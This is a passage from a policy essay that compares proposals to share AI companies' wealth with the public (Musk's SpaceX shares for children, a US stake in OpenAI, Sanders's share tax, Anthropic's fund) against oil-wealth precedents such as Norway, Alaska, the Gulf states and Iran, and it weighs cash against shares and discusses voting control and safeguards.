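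The shares will go into Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025 as tax-advantaged investment accounts for children. More than 60 million of the nearly 70 million accounts opened automatically, and SpaceX has not said whether a child qualifies before a parent claims the account. Families cannot refuse the shares and generally cannot sell them for five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first. If every account received both shares, children would own about 1 per cent of SpaceX but have only about 0.2 per cent of the votes, while Musk would still control roughly 82 per cent. He has promised another share every year without explaining how, and he could change his mind.

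Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed giving shares to the government instead. In July, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the talks were at an early stage. Cellini values the 5 per cent stake at about $42.6 billion. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports a wider plan in which other leading AI companies would each contribute 5 per cent too. The government's shares might or might not carry voting rights. Either side could drop the idea, and by late October Cellini had found no sign of progress since July.

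Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own far more. His bill, introduced in June, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office estimates that the resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion. A seven-member commission would use the shares' votes to block decisions that would harm the public. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first. If it became law, a later Congress could repeal it.

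None of these offers would give people enough to live on. Even Sanders's fund would hold only about $20,000 per American, compared with roughly $350,000 per Norwegian in Norway's oil fund. If Sanders's fund paid out 3 per cent a year, the rate in Norway's guideline, each American would get about $600 a year. The fund's shares would presumably be worth much more if AI did nearly all the work, but people would then also need much more income from them.

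### How the offers compare with oil income

The table pairs each offer with the oil case it most resembles.

| Offer or oil case | Is it a legal right? | Can recipients remove those who run it? | Can they sell or lose it? | Does the payer still need them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | No | No | The board can withhold it | Partly, for custom and goodwill |
| Gulf citizens' benefits | Partly | No | They lose it with their citizenship | Partly, for loyalty and state service |
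| Musk's SpaceX shares | Only after delivery | No | They can sell after the lock-up | Hardly |
| Alaska's dividend | No | Yes, at elections | Politicians can cut it every year | Yes, for votes |
| Government stake in OpenAI | No | Only by changing the government | The government could sell it | Yes, for taxes and votes |
| Gulf states' oil shareholdings | No | No | The ruler controls the income | Partly, for loyalty and state service |
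| Sanders's fund | Not for individuals | Indirectly, through Congress | Congress could abolish it | Yes, for taxes and votes |
| Norway's oil fund | Not for individuals | Yes, through parliament | Parliament could spend it | Yes, for taxes and votes |

Anthropic's fund resembles the beginnings of Gulf welfare, when a ruler such as Sheikh Abdullah of Kuwait decided to share the oil money. People can hope for a payment but have no claim to one. Gulf governments later found it hard to withdraw benefits from citizens as a whole, and a fund that paid people regularly might become hard to close for the same reason. Unlike a Gulf ruler, Anthropic operates under a government that can tax it.

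A SpaceX share is in one way more secure than Alaska's dividend, because a governor can veto next year's payment, as Bill Walker did in 2016, but not a share that a child already owns. The share can still lose value. *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it fell by about 13 per cent between Musk's first promise and his second. Alaskans could also vote Walker out, whereas the shares of all the children in America combined would not carry enough votes to outvote Musk.

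The proposed stake in OpenAI recalls the 1970s, when oil-producing governments became shareholders in the companies that pumped their oil. Saudi Arabia took 25 per cent of Aramco in 1973 and owned all of it by 1980, so a first stake can grow. Andersen and Ross's study suggests that oil began to protect dictatorships only after such takeovers. A stake of $42.6 billion is far too small to have that effect on a government that collects more than $5 trillion a year. A more immediate worry is that the government would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate.

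An elected legislature would have final authority over Sanders's fund, as it does over Norway's. But Norway's fund invests only abroad and may not own more than 10 per cent of a listed company, so it spreads its risks and stays out of management. Sanders's fund would own half the shares in a few American companies and use them to influence decisions. Equinor, the Norwegian oil company, is a closer precedent. The state has held a controlling stake in it for decades without damaging Norway's democracy, though it mostly leaves commercial decisions to the company. A commission with blocking power over the AI industry would give anyone who captured it much more power than control of Equinor would.

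AI companies still need workers, customers and political goodwill, and the government still needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to please the public with offers of dividends or public ownership. It is harder to know how far they would keep their promises without those reasons. The Gulf states provide only partial evidence, because their rulers still need their citizens' loyalty.

### Cash or shares

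Many supporters of redistribution would rather give people money than shares. Trammell and Ho point out that someone with a basic income could buy bonds, shares with or without votes, or a family farm, or could buy no assets and rely on the next payment. Cash is also simpler, because nobody has to choose the companies or write rules about sales. A parent who is behind on the rent can use $255 today but may have to wait until mid-2032 to sell both SpaceX shares, because Musk's own share will arrive no earlier than June 2027.

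Trammell and Ho also give reasons a government might hand out capital anyway. People used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership can harm everyone else if the richest owners use their machines to gain political power, so one person's decision to buy shares partly protects others, even if they buy none themselves. A state fund may also invest at lower cost and buy into private companies that small savers cannot.

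Inflation can also erode cash payments, as it did in Iran. In December 2010 the government cut energy subsidies and began paying nearly everyone the same monthly amount, one of the closest things to a basic income that an oil state has tried. It then left the payment at 455,000 rials per person for more than a decade while prices rose more than fivefold, so Iranians lost most of the benefit without any decision to cancel it. A law could link payments to prices, but a government that people cannot remove could stop applying it. Shares offer some protection against inflation because companies can raise their prices.

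Shares in AI companies offer much less control than the word "ownership" suggests. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Founders typically use such structures to keep most of the votes. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. If Anthropic's fund gave its shares to the public, those shares would normally gain votes on transfer, but all the shares of that class together can never have more than 49.9 per cent of the votes.

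Equal votes would help less than one might expect. Someone with one vote among billions has little reason to study a company's plans, and shareholders who want change have to find and persuade one another. People may also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia, another oil producer, gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and a few rich investors ended up in control.

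The objection is strong against schemes like Musk's, which spread votes thinly among millions of people. It is weaker if shareholders pool their votes and elect someone to cast them, though they then need a way to remove that person.

### Safeguards with and without a precedent

Widely held shares have lasted in Alaska. After companies found a huge oil field at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, Alaska Natives' unresolved land claims held up the pipeline. Congress settled the claims in 1971 by transferring about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion, mostly to new Native corporations. Around 80,000 Alaska Natives received shares in the corporations. Shareholders elect the directors and cannot sell their shares unless they vote to lift the ban on sales.

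Alaska Natives had leverage for a few years because the oil companies could not build their pipeline without a settlement. They used it to obtain property and voting rights that they still hold half a century later. One serious gap is that people born after the settlement generally have to inherit shares unless existing shareholders vote to issue new ones. The arrangement also depends on American courts. Saudi princes and businessmen owned their wealth outright and still signed much of it over in 2017, so shares are poor protection against a ruler who controls the courts and police.

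Governments have tried other safeguards for their oil funds. Alaska's constitution protects its fund's principal, and Norway and Timor-Leste limit withdrawals, though Timor-Leste applies its limit less strictly. Alaskans have long debated whether to guarantee the dividend in the constitution as well, but have not done so.

No oil producer has paid a regular dividend to people in other countries. Musk's gift would go only to children in the United States, and the stake in OpenAI would belong to the American government. A translator in Manila who lost her work to an American AI system would have no claim under either. Anthropic's fund could pay people abroad but does not have to. Unlike the oil funds of Norway, Alaska and Timor-Leste, Sanders's commission would be meant to restrain the industry that supplies the money.

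Kill switches are the least tested idea. Trammell and Ho admit that building ways to destroy vital equipment would be immensely risky if governments did it badly. Perhaps the nearest precedent is the strike by Iran's oil workers, who had stopped nearly all of the country's exports by the end of December 1978. The shah left within weeks. The strikers had this power because they operated the wells and refineries, and they succeeded because enough of them stopped work together. People who each owned a few machines would have to coordinate in the same way before automated security forces could find them and take their switches.
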